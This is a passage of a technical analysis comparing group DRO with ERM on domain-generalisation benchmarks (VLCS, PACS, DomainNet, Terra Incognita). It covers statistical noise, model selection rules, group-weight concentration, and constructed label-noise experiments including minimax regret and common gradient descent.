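Chairs make up 32% of SUN09 but only 3% of LabelMe, where nearly half the images show cars. Birds and dogs account for 22% of VOC2007 but only 1.6% of SUN09, so a model that misclassified every bird and dog in SUN09 would lose only 1.6 points of accuracy there. Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022) argue in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* that class imbalance is intrinsic to the standard multi-domain benchmarks and that earlier work overlooked it.

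The collections also differ in what a label means. Caltech101 mostly shows one object at a time. Its images of people show faces, and its dogs are all dalmatians. LabelMe and SUN09 contain whole scenes such as streets and rooms, and a street scene often includes both cars and pedestrians. VLCS gives each image a single label, so a model can name an object that is in the picture and still be marked wrong. This probably explains part of the spread in held-out accuracy, which for ERM ranges from about 64% on LabelMe to 98% on Caltech101.

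### Two releases of the DomainBed results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published VLCS results twice. ERM scored 77.4% and group DRO 77.2% in the July 2020 release, and 77.5% and 76.7% in the 2021 release. The table gives held-out accuracy from both releases under training-domain validation. Its 2021 values come from the reprint in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022).

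| Held-out domain | ERM, 2020 | Group DRO, 2020 | Change | ERM, 2021 | Group DRO, 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.6% | 97.7% | +0.1 | 97.7% | 97.3% | −0.4 |
| LabelMe | 63.3% | 62.5% | −0.8 | 64.3% | 63.4% | −0.9 |
| SUN09 | 72.2% | 70.1% | −2.1 | 73.4% | 69.5% | −3.9 |
| VOC2007 | 76.4% | 78.4% | +2.0 | 74.6% | 76.7% | +2.1 |
| Average | 77.4% | 77.2% | −0.2 | 77.5% | 76.7% | −0.8 |

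SUN09 is the main reason for the lower average in 2021. Each domain's change counts for a quarter in the average, so SUN09 lowers it by 0.98 points, VOC2007 raises it by 0.53, and the other two domains together lower it by 0.33.

LabelMe is the worst held-out domain for both methods, and group DRO scores slightly lower there in both releases, so its lower average does not come with better worst-domain accuracy. The objective does not guarantee an improvement on LabelMe, because training contains no LabelMe images when LabelMe is the test domain.

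Group DRO's 76.7% is the lowest VLCS average among the 14 methods in the 2021 results, but the range is narrow. CORAL, which matches the statistics of features across domains, has the highest average at 78.8%, only 2.1 points above Group DRO. Changes to ERM have mattered about as much. The best VLCS average published before DomainBed was 75.9%, from a specialised method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz beat it by 1.5 points with plain ERM, and they suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning made the difference.

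### How much of the fall is noise

The 2021 averages have standard errors of 0.4 for ERM and 0.6 for group DRO, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72. The fall of 0.8 points is therefore 1.1 standard errors. With only three repeats of each method, a difference must reach about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.0 points here, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The July 2020 fall of 0.2 points is 0.3 standard errors. If the true gap were 0.8 points, about 20 repeats of the whole study would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

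The fall on SUN09 is harder to attribute to chance. In 2021 it was 4.1 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time in a single domain, and about 6% of the time in at least one of four. But accuracy on SUN09 also fell in the 2020 release, by 2.4 standard errors.

Group DRO did not consistently lower accuracy under the other two selection rules. In the July 2020 figures, its average was higher than ERM's under leave-one-domain-out selection (77.5% against 76.8%) and lower under oracle selection (77.4% against 77.8%). The 2021 figures, which *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) reprints, follow the same pattern, with 77.9% against 77.2% under leave-one-domain-out selection and 77.4% against 77.6% under oracle selection. The next table gives group DRO's accuracy minus ERM's, in points. It omits Caltech101, where the two methods never differed by more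 than 1.4 points.

| Selection rule | Release | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 2020 | −0.8 | −2.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| | 2021 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 2020 | −1.3 | +3.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| | 2021 | +3.8 | +0.2 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Oracle | 2020 | +1.2 | −4.5 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| | 2021 | −2.0 | +1.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

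The six differences in the last column average −0.03. They are not independent, because within a release the rules choose among largely the same hyperparameter settings, but they make a consistent disadvantage for group DRO unlikely. Results on SUN09 are especially erratic. Under the oracle rule, group DRO lost 4.5 points there in one release and gained 1.9 in the next. On LabelMe, the worst domain for both methods in every row, the six differences average exactly zero.

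On this evidence, the two methods tie on VLCS. Group DRO may lose accuracy on SUN09 when the model is selected by training-domain accuracy, since that loss appears in both releases.

### Reprinted figures and new runs

The 76.7% figure can look better established than it is because so many papers repeat it. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) took it from DomainBed within months. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) also repeat it. In all three papers, the figure comes from the same three repeats with a ResNet-50.

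*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) reports VLCS figures that match neither release, so they apparently come from new runs. Group DRO averages 77.0%, compared with 76.5% for ERM. It gains 1.1 points on LabelMe, 0.4 on SUN09 and 0.8 on VOC2007, and loses 0.3 on Caltech101. It also ties with the paper's proposed method. None of the per-domain gaps reaches 2.8 standard errors, so the results do not prove that group DRO helps, but they do count against the idea that it reliably does harm on VLCS.

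Other papers report new results for only one of the two methods. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares a new ERM run, which had its own hyperparameter search and reached 77.9% under oracle selection, with group DRO's old 77.4%. This widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 points, although group DRO was not retrained. Most methods score within two points of each other on this dataset, so a new search for one method can easily change the ranking.

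*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) proposes a method that trains a classification head on a fixed representation from a newer pretrained model, and compares it with baselines including group DRO on Colored MNIST, PACS and Office-Home. Fixed features could suit group DRO in one respect, because a linear head makes the loss convex and Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof can then apply. The proof can't apply when every layer of a ResNet-50 is trained, and it covers only the training domains.

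### Why group DRO might gain nothing

Even a tie between group DRO and ordinary ERM on VLCS would need explaining, because group DRO clearly beat ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. There are at least four possible explanations, but there is little evidence from VLCS itself for any of them.

One possibility is that group DRO puts nearly all its weight on a single hard training domain. With SUN09 held out, training uses Caltech101, LabelMe and VOC2007. LabelMe plausibly has the highest loss of the three, because many of its scenes could carry more than one of the five labels. Yeom and colleagues report that training in the DomainBed framework typically lasts 5,000 steps. Suppose that LabelMe's loss averages 0.1 more than that of each other domain over those steps. The table shows the final group weights for three values of the step size η.

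| η | LabelMe's weight relative to each other domain | LabelMe's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 times | 45% |
| 0.01 (DomainBed's default) | 148 times | 99% |
| 0.1 | more than 10²¹ times | practically 100% |

A modest but lasting difference in loss is thus enough to make group DRO train on LabelMe alone, unless η is near the bottom of the range in DomainBed's code.

Putting nearly all the weight on LabelMe could lower accuracy on SUN09 because the model would train on few chairs. With equal weights on the three training domains, about 8% of the weighted training data are chairs. With nearly all the weight on LabelMe, the share falls to about 3%, whereas 32% of the images in SUN09 are chairs. If the model recognised 12 percentage points fewer of them as a result, its accuracy on SUN09 would fall by 3.8 points, close to the 3.9 in the 2021 figures. Birds and dogs can't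 account for a fall of that size, since they are only 1.6% of SUN09. This explanation is a conjecture. DomainBed's tables give neither the accuracy on each class nor the final group weights, either of which would help to test it. The experiments with unequal label noise, described in a later section, test the broader idea that a hard domain can dominate training.

Yang, Wang and Katabi have evidence that differing class mixes harm a model. They trained a ResNet-18 with ERM on two collections of digit images and always tested it on balanced data. Accuracy was 90.5% when both collections had the same balanced mix of classes, and lowest when each was imbalanced in its own way. In that case, the network also represented the same digit differently in the two collections, apparently because identifying the collection helped it predict the label. On standard VLCS, a method they designed to correct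 for such imbalance scored 78.5%, compared with 77.5% for ERM. That gain of 2.0 standard errors is suggestive at most. On Terra Incognita, where they found the most severe imbalance, the same method raised held-out accuracy from 46.1% to 50.2%. These experiments concern class mixes in general and don't show that group DRO's weights make the problem worse.

Another possible cause is too little regularisation. For the photograph datasets, DomainBed randomly draws the weight decay, which serves as the L2 penalty, from the range 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and sets dropout to 0, 0.1 or 0.5. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO became effective with strong penalties of 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. DomainBed's maximum is 10 to 100 times lower, and three quarters of its draws fall below 0.001. The comparison is rough because the Adam optimiser can rescale the effect of the penalty.

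The training runs are also long for so few images. With DomainBed's default batch of 32 images per domain, 5,000 steps go through Caltech101's training images about 140 times and VOC2007's about 60 times. A ResNet-50 could fit nearly all of them by then, which would leave group DRO with hardly any loss to redistribute. However, DomainBed randomly crops, flips and recolours the images, which makes them harder to memorise, and only the oracle rule forbids choosing an earlier checkpoint. Training losses would show whether the networks reach this point, and a search over stronger penalties would show whether it matters, but DomainBed's results include neither. Fitting nearly all the images would also tend to make group DRO behave like ERM, which could explain a tie but does little to explain group DRO's lower accuracy on SUN09.

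A third possible cause, DomainBed's sampling, can't matter much on VLCS. Judging by the code discussed in the first section, DomainBed's ERM already gives each domain equal weight, so group DRO gains no advantage by balancing them. That advantage would have been small on VLCS anyway, because the largest domain has only 2.4 times as many images as the smallest, whereas the largest group in Waterbirds is 62 times the size of the smallest. With SUN09 held out, plain pooling would give Caltech101 19% of the weight, LabelMe 36% and VOC2007 45%, which isn't far from a third each.

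The last possible cause is that group DRO takes the worst case over the wrong groups. The collection a photograph comes from may be a poor guide to how new photographs will differ from the training ones. Splitting the images by camera angle, clutter or class might prepare a model better than splitting them by source. *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* (2021) provides the most direct evidence. It describes methods that replace the original domain labels with new group labels and then train on the new groups. One of them, GroupDRO++, beat both ERM and standard group DRO in average accuracy across a set of benchmarks that includes VLCS. The paper also notes that standard group DRO often did worse than ERM, despite having the domain labels.

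This supports the idea that the choice of groups matters, but the paper's VLCS results for standard group DRO are identical to DomainBed's 2021 figures in every domain. The paper therefore seems to compare new runs with reprinted results, and part of the gain could come from other differences in training.

### When training includes the test domains

If group DRO does poorly on VLCS only because the test domain is new, it should do better once every domain appears in training. In 2022, Yang, Wang and Katabi built a version of VLCS that allows this comparison, called VLCS-MLT (for multi-domain long-tailed recognition). They set aside validation and test sets with the same number of images for each class in each domain, and trained on the rest. The training set includes all four domains and keeps their uneven class mixes. Yeom and colleagues include this benchmark in their February 2026 paper,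 but they copied the results for ERM and group DRO from the 2022 study.

| Accuracy on VLCS-MLT | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average over domains | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Worst domain | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| Domain–class pairs with over 100 training images | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| Pairs with 20 to 100 training images | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Pairs with no training images | 32.9% | 34.5% |

Group DRO is slightly ahead on average and in the worst domain, which is consistent with its objective, but the differences are small enough to make this another tie. The average rises by 0.4 points, with a standard deviation over three runs of 0.4 for each method, and the worst domain rises by 0.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.3. The change from a loss of 0.8 points on unseen domains to a gain of 0.4 on seen ones fits the view that group DRO suits subpopulation shift better than domain shift, but it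 is too small to establish that.

ERM reaches only 53.6% in the worst domain here, although it scored 64.3% on LabelMe when that domain was held out from training. Differences between the test sets explain at least part of this gap. People, cars and chairs dominate standard VLCS, so rare classes have little effect on a model's accuracy. In the balanced version, birds in SUN09 count as much as people in SUN09, and some class-domain pairs have no training images.

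Group DRO did less well on the other long-tailed benchmarks in the 2022 study. Its worst-domain accuracy was 68.7% on the Office-Home version, compared with 71.3% for ERM, and 66.6% on the Terra Incognita version, compared with 67.4%. It also trailed ERM in worst-domain accuracy on the PACS and DomainNet versions. Including the test domains in training is therefore not enough to ensure that group DRO outperforms ERM, even on the kind of measure it is designed to improve.

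Part of the reason may be that a domain is too coarse a group when the rare cases are classes within it. On the Terra Incognita version, accuracy on domain–class pairs with fewer than 20 training images fell from 66.1% under ERM to 38.9% under group DRO. Raising a domain's weight raises the weight of both its common and rare classes, so the common ones still dominate the domain's average loss. Waterbirds and CelebA avoid this problem because their groups combine the class with the misleading cue. On VLCS-MLT, however, using domain–class pairs did not reliably improve accuracy in the worst domain. Three of the four variants of Yang, Wang and Katabi's method scored below group DRO's 54.1%, and the fourth reached 55.4%. Yeom and colleagues' method, which brings features of the same class closer together across domains, reached 57.4%.

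## DomainNet and PACS: a large loss and one that depends on model selection

On VLCS, the gap between group DRO and ERM is small enough to be due to chance. On DomainNet, group DRO trails ERM by 7.5 points under training-domain validation, the largest gap on any of DomainBed's seven datasets. Its losses on PACS and Terra Incognita are smaller and appear only under some model selection rules. A rule can only choose among the models that training has produced, so if a loss disappears when the rule can use images from the test domain, that suggests selection caused it. If the loss remains, training is the more likely cause.

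PACS has seven classes in four styles, from photos to sketches. DomainNet is 59 times larger, with 345 classes and six domains. The table gives average held-out accuracy on these datasets and on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's July 2020 release.

| Dataset | Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Training-domain validation | 41.2% | 33.7% | −7.5 |
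| | Leave-one-domain-out | 40.8% | 32.8% | −8.0 |
| | Oracle | 41.6% | 34.0% | −7.6 |
| PACS | Training-domain validation | 85.7% | 84.1% | −1.6 |
| | Leave-one-domain-out | 83.3% | 83.1% | −0.2 |
| | Oracle | 87.1% | 87.2% | +0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | Training-domain validation | 47.2% | 47.0% | −0.2 |
| | Leave-one-domain-out | 46.2% | 42.5% | −3.7 |
| | Oracle | 52.7% | 53.1% | +0.4 |

The DomainNet averages have standard errors of at most 0.2 points, so each of the three gaps is more than 26 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Group DRO also has the lowest DomainNet accuracy of the nine methods under every rule. Its average over all seven datasets is 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ERM, and DomainNet accounts for about three quarters of that difference.

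### Every held-out domain in DomainNet gets worse

The fall on DomainNet does not come from one unusual domain. These are the held-out accuracies under training-domain validation:

| Held-out domain | ERM | Group DRO | Change | Share of ERM's accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 58.4% | 47.8% | −10.6 | 18% |
| Infographics | 19.2% | 17.1% | −2.1 | 11% |
| Paintings | 46.3% | 36.6% | −9.7 | 21% |
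| Quick drawings | 12.8% | 8.8% | −4.0 | 31% |
| Real photos | 60.6% | 51.5% | −9.1 | 15% |
| Sketches | 49.7% | 40.7% | −9.0 | 18% |

Group DRO loses the fewest points on infographics and quick drawings, where ERM's accuracy is already low. Relative to ERM's accuracy, group DRO's loss is largest on quick drawings, at nearly a third. Both methods are least accurate on quick drawings, so group DRO has a lower worst-domain accuracy than ERM as well as a lower average.

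### Selection on PACS and Terra Incognita

The whole drop on PACS comes from sketches. With sketches held out, ERM reaches 79.1% and group DRO 72.1% under training-domain validation. That gap lowers group DRO's average by 1.75 points, while the other three domains together raise it slightly. Under the oracle rule, however, group DRO reaches 80.6% on sketches and ERM 80.4%. The search therefore produced group DRO models as good at sketches as ERM's, but selecting by accuracy on art, cartoons and photos missed them.

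Training-domain accuracy may be a poor way to choose among models on PACS because nearly every model scores well on it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim plotted risk, a measure of average error, for many checkpoints of their own method. Risk on the training domains stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, while risk on the held-out domain ranged from about 0.02 to 0.34. Two models with the same held-out domain and the same training-domain risk could differ by about 0.2 in held-out risk. If group DRO's models behave similarly, choosing among them by training-domain accuracy is not much better than choosing at random.

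Leave-one-domain-out selection almost closes the gap between ERM and group DRO on PACS, but it doesn't choose better models for sketches. Under this rule, accuracy on sketches falls to 73.5% for ERM and 70.7% for group DRO. The gap narrows because group DRO gains 3.2 points on art.

The large loss on sketches did not recur in the 2021 release. In those figures, which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reprint, ERM scores 79.3% on sketches and group DRO 78.3%. Group DRO's average is still lower than ERM's, at 84.4% against 85.5%, but the loss is spread over all four domains and is only about 1.7 standard errors. The 2020 loss on sketches was 6.1 standard errors, but a standard error estimated from three repeats can be much too small.

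On Terra Incognita, the 2020 loss also depends on the selection rule, but here it occurs mainly under leave-one-domain-out selection and comes entirely from camera location L100. In the 2021 figures, which Yeom and colleagues appear to reprint, group DRO also trails by 2.9 points under training-domain validation. Neither rule reliably selects group DRO's better models on this dataset.

### How far the oracle comparison can go

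The oracle rule favours methods whose runs vary a lot, because the best of 20 widely scattered results tends to lie further above the average than the best of 20 similar ones. On PACS, moving from training-domain validation to the oracle rule raised group DRO's accuracy by 3.1 points and ERM's by only 1.4. Group DRO's typical run may therefore be worse than ERM's, even though their best runs tie under the oracle rule.

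A loss to ERM under oracle selection also depends on which step sizes η were searched. Group DRO with η near zero is almost the same as DomainBed's ERM, so a wide enough search would always include a group DRO model about as accurate as ERM's. On DomainNet, oracle selection raised group DRO's accuracy by only 0.3 points over training-domain validation, so the search apparently contained no such model. The failure comes from training with the values of η that DomainBed tried, and a much smaller η might avoid it.

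### DomainNet with all six domains in training

Yang, Wang and Katabi's long-tailed version of DomainNet gives a second way to separate the effect of model selection from that of training. As in their version of VLCS, all the domains appear in training, and the validation set is balanced like the test set. If unseen domains or poor selection caused all of group DRO's loss in accuracy, it should match ERM here.

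The gap remains on the DomainNet version, where average accuracy is 58.6% for ERM and 53.6% for group DRO, with standard deviations over three runs of at most 0.2 points. On domain–class pairs with 20 to 100 training images, accuracy is 56.1% for ERM and 49.1% for group DRO. The PACS version fits the selection explanation, with averages of 97.1% for ERM and 97.0% for group DRO. On the Terra Incognita version, group DRO's average is 3.3 points lower than ERM's, so training may be part of the problem there as well, at least when rare and common classes count equally in the test.

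The DomainNet results for single domains are what one would expect if group DRO had put most of its weight on quick drawings. That was the only domain on which it beat ERM, with 63.9% compared with 62.8%. On infographics, the worst domain for both methods, group DRO scored 25.9% and ERM 29.4%.

Group DRO can neglect the domain with the lowest test accuracy because it weights domains by their training loss. The network may have fitted the infographics in the training set while failing to recognise new ones. Quick drawings could then have the highest training loss without having the lowest test accuracy. The same generalisation gap limited group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, and here it could direct the weight to the wrong domain.

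### How the weights could end up on one domain

DomainBed's loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Its lowest possible value depends on how ambiguous the images are. If a rough drawing could equally well show any of three objects, a model does best by assigning each a probability of one third, which gives an average loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A clear photograph can have a loss close to zero.

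Suppose that quick drawings have a loss 1.1 higher than each of the other four training domains throughout a run. With η = 0.01, DomainBed's default, they hold half of the total weight after about 126 steps. With η = 0.001, they reach half after about 1,260 steps and 98% after 5,000. The value 0.001 is the lowest in the search range in DomainBed's code, and Yang, Wang and Katabi list the same range for their own search. The figure of 1.1 is invented, but if the real difference is close to it, every η in the range leads to training mostly on one domain. This would explain why even oracle selection finds no good model. In the earlier VLCS example, where the difference was 0.1, the hardest domain had 45% of the weight with η = 0.001.

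Losses can also differ more between domains on DomainNet while the model is learning, because DomainNet has more classes. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 345 ≈ 5.8 on DomainNet and ln 7 ≈ 1.9 on PACS, so losses on DomainNet can spread over a wider range.

Measured losses vary widely between domains. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that one group DRO model's loss ranged from 0.012 to 0.820 across the domains of PACS, and another's from 0.072 to 2.940 across those of Office-Home. These ranges include the held-out domain and were measured on trained models, so they don't show how far apart the training domains' losses were while the weights were changing.

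Concentration of weight on quick drawings also can't explain all of the DomainNet results. When quick drawings are held out, group DRO never trains on them, yet its accuracy is still 4.0 points lower than ERM's. In that case, the weight would have to go to some other domain, perhaps infographics.

### Fewer useful examples and too few steps

Concentrated weights also waste most of each batch. Group DRO changes how much the images count, but each training domain still supplies 32 of them by default. A common measure of how many equally weighted images would give a similarly precise gradient is

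32 / (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄² + q₅²).

The effective batch size is 160 with equal weights on five domains, 80 with a weight of 0.6 on one domain and 0.1 on each of the others, and 32 with all the weight on one domain. When the weight is concentrated on one domain, Group DRO takes noisier steps than ERM for the same computation and learns little from the other 128 images.

On DomainNet, there is little training time to make up for this. At the default batch size, 5,000 steps cover the training images only about twice, compared with about 80 times on PACS. A domain with a small weight may therefore get enough passes for the network to learn it on PACS but not on DomainNet. *SWAD* (2021) reports that even ERM does not converge on DomainNet in 5,000 steps, and that tripling the number of steps raised its average held-out accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%. If group DRO learns more slowly, a fixed limit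 of 5,000 steps would reduce its accuracy more than ERM's.

Slow training is unlikely to be the whole cause, however. Yang, Wang and Katabi trained on their version of DomainNet for 15,000 steps, about six passes through the data, to make sure the models converged. Group DRO still trailed by 5.0 points. That gap is smaller than the 7.5 points in DomainBed, but the extra steps may not be the reason, since the two experiments also used different test data. Longer training could even make concentration worse, because differences in loss accumulate in the group weights.

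### Measurements that would separate the causes

None of these studies reports the group weights or each domain's training loss on DomainNet, so the cause of the failure there is untested. Collecting the missing data would take little work. DomainBed's update function for group DRO returns only the weighted total loss, but it keeps the weights in a buffer that PyTorch, the software library it uses, saves along with the model. Anyone with a saved model could therefore read the final weights without any new training. If they are close to equal, concentration of weight can't be the cause.

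If one domain does hold nearly all the weight, further runs could show how that lowers accuracy. One could train ERM from the start with group DRO's final weights held fixed. If it loses about the same 7.5 points, the choice of domain is enough to explain the failure, and changes in the weights during training matter little. One could then keep those fixed weights but draw more images from the favoured domain, so that each step has as many effective examples as ordinary ERM. Any accuracy this recovers was lost to noisy gradients. Running group DRO and ordinary ERM for 15,000 steps or more under DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out evaluation would test the step limit, because a gap caused by slow training should shrink as training continues.

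## Domains with unequal label noise: constructed experiments

The DomainNet results would make sense if group DRO put nearly all its weight on a domain whose loss stays high whatever the model does. That explanation is untested on DomainNet, but other researchers have built small problems in which they control the amount of label noise in each domain. These experiments show how group DRO responds to a loss that no model can remove.

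### Loss that no model can remove

Take a task with two classes and two training domains. One domain's labels are all correct, while a random 20% of the other's are wrong. Suppose the model recognises the true class of every image and gives it the same probability each time. Its average cross-entropy losses are then:

| Probability given to the true class | Clean domain | Domain with 20% wrong labels |
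|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.929 |

More confidence always lowers the loss on the clean domain. On the noisy domain, the loss falls only until the model's confidence reaches 80%, the share of correct labels. After that it rises, because a confident model has a large loss on each wrong label. The noisy domain has the higher loss in every row but the first, where the two are equal. Group DRO therefore settles at 80%, as would training on the noisy domain alone. ERM with equal weights settles at 90%, since 10% of the labels are wrong overall.

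The models in the last three rows classify every image correctly, so this kind of noise raises the loss without lowering accuracy. Accuracy falls if the clean domain contains something the noisy one lacks, such as a style or a class, because group DRO then hardly trains on it.

A large network can get below 0.500 by memorising the wrong labels. But the regularisation that group DRO needs discourages memorisation, so label noise tends to remain in the training losses.

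### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of the problem. The task is to estimate the means of two distributions with a single number, which must be either 0.3 or 0.6. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Its average is the squared distance between the estimate and the distribution's mean, plus the variance of the outcomes, which is 0 for the first distribution and 0.25 for the second.

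| Estimate | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because its worst loss is lower. Yet 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means, while 0.6 is 0.5 away from the first. Choosing 0.6 increases the loss on the first distribution by 0.21 and reduces the loss on the second by 0.03. If any number were allowed, Group DRO would choose 0.5, the best estimate for the second distribution alone. The loss would then be 0.16 on the first distribution and 0.25 on the second, so the first would have no influence on the choice.

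Minimax regret, the alternative that Agarwal and Zhang propose, minimises the largest regret instead of the largest loss. With R_P(f) for the loss of model f on distribution P, the objective is

min over f of max over P of [ R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′) ].

In the example, the lowest reachable losses are 0.04 and 0.26. The estimate 0.3 has regrets of 0 and 0.03, while 0.6 has regrets of 0.21 and 0, so 0.3 is the minimax regret choice.

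ERM with equal weights also chooses 0.3, but the two objectives can differ when one kind of group is more common than another. In the simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the worst-case regret of a model fitted to the pooled data rose substantially as one kind of group became more common.

Agarwal and Zhang's second example favours group DRO. It has three models and two distributions, and one of the losses is 0.5 plus a small amount, here set to 0.01.

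| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B and group DRO selects C. C is arguably the better choice, since its loss is 0.01 higher than B's on the first distribution and 0.5 lower on the second. It also has the lowest average loss of the three. Minimax regret selects B because it measures regret on the first distribution against model A, which has zero loss there, and no model with a tolerable loss on the second distribution comes near that. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

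Regret also requires an estimate of the lowest reachable loss on each domain, which is hard to get for a large network. A network that can memorise its training data can reach almost zero training loss on any domain, noisy or clean, so regret computed from training losses would be nearly the same as the loss itself. Minimising the worst regret can also be computationally hard. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, in its setting, the problem becomes NP-hard under general convex constraints on the possible test distributions, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

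### One noisy group out of three

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested group DRO on data with unequal label noise. Each data point has two coordinates, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its true label depends on whether their sum is positive. The three training groups have 450, 450 and 100 points. Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the first group's training labels, but no test labels, and then fitted a linear classifier.

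A linear classifier can't memorise the flipped labels, so the first group's loss stayed above that of the other two groups. Group DRO ended up training only on that group and ignoring the 550 points with correct labels. Its worst-group loss on clean test data, averaged over six runs, was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Piratla and colleagues' method. Group DRO's fitted parameters also varied more from run to run, with a variance of 1.88 compared with 0.32.

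Low confidence can account for nearly all of that 0.35. With unlimited data from the noisy group alone, the best-fitting linear classifier has the correct boundary, but its loss on clean data is about 0.36. The same calculation gives about 0.23 for ERM on the pooled data and 0.20 for ERM with equal group weights. Piratla and colleagues' comparison for this setting doesn't include ERM, so it shows that group DRO does badly but not that their method beats ERM.

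This failure goes further than the one in Agarwal and Zhang's example, where the noise is part of the test distribution. Group DRO achieves the lowest worst-case loss in that example, so the dispute is over whether that is the right goal. Here the test labels are clean, and another method has a lower worst-group loss than group DRO on the test data, so group DRO doesn't achieve even the goal it was designed for.

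### Common gradient descent

Piratla and colleagues' method, common gradient descent (CGD), favours the group whose training most lowers the total loss across all groups. Let g_i be the gradient of group i's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A small training step on group i lowers group j's loss by about the step size times the dot product g_i · g_j. The total loss therefore falls most when the step is on the group whose gradient has the largest dot product with the sum of all the groups' gradients.

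CGD does not jump to that group at once. Like group DRO, it keeps a set of weights, multiplies each by an exponential and renormalises. In the implementation, group i's weight is multiplied by exp(η × s_i), where

s_i = sum over all groups j of √(L_i L_j) × cos(angle between g_i and g_j).

If the gradients of different groups are at right angles, only group i's own term is left, so s_i = L_i and the update is the same as group DRO's.

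Suppose the noisy group has a loss of 0.5 and two clean groups each have a loss of 0.2, which are roughly the losses in the two-class example when the model's confidence is 82%. At that point, lowering confidence would reduce the noisy group's loss but raise the clean groups' losses, so their gradients point in opposite directions. The noisy group's score is 0.5 − 2√0.1 = −0.13, and each clean group's is 0.2 + 0.2 − √0.1 = 0.08. CGD therefore lowers the noisy group's weight, whereas group DRO would raise it. Early in training, when all the gradients agree, CGD also raises the noisy group's weight, but training on that group then reduces the other groups' losses too.

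The convergence proof for CGD shows that the method reaches a point where the gradient of the average group loss is close to zero, even if the losses are not convex. ERM with equal group weights minimises the same average, so the proof gives no guarantee for the worst group's loss. The proof also covers the version with plain dot products, not the rescaled one that Piratla and colleagues used in their experiments.

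### Rotated boundaries and handwritten digits

Group DRO can also fail when all the labels are correct but one group is tiny. In a second experiment, Piratla and colleagues gave each group its own true boundary, rotated by 30 degrees from one group to the next. The left and centre groups had 499 training points each, and the right group had 2. The centre boundary is the best compromise because it misclassifies one sixth of the points in each outer group, while the left boundary misclassifies a third of the right group.

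Group DRO divided its weight equally between the left and right groups. This is a reasonable way to reach the centre, but it makes half of the training depend on two points. CGD trained mostly on the centre group, whose gradient agrees best with those of the other groups. CGD's worst-group loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO.

A third experiment added a misleading feature that matched the label in one group of 490 points and contradicted it in a second group of 20. In the third group, also of 490 points, the feature was only weakly linked to the label. Group DRO balanced its weight between the first two groups, while CGD trained mostly on the third.

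Piratla and colleagues repeated all three experiments with a ResNet-18 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the three groups had 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images.

| Experiment | Linear classifier, worst-group loss: group DRO | CGD | MNIST, worst-group accuracy: group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise in one group | 0.35 | 0.25 | 85.9% | 88.8% |
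| Rotation | 0.77 | 0.59 | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| Misleading feature | 0.70 | 0.43 | 95.0% | 96.4% |

In the MNIST noise experiment, CGD leads by 2.9 points, and each method has a standard deviation of 1.0 over three runs, so noise in one group seems able to reduce accuracy as well as confidence. However, the amount of noise is unclear. The main text describes a setup similar to the linear one, but the appendix describes randomly flipping all the labels in the first group, which would be far more than 20% noise.

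The groups are also random splits of the same digits, so they differ only in label noise. Average accuracy was 86.0% for group DRO and 88.9% for CGD, almost identical to the worst-group figures. The experiment therefore measures how much training on noisy labels lowers accuracy overall. It can't show how group DRO would balance that loss against a real weakness in another group.

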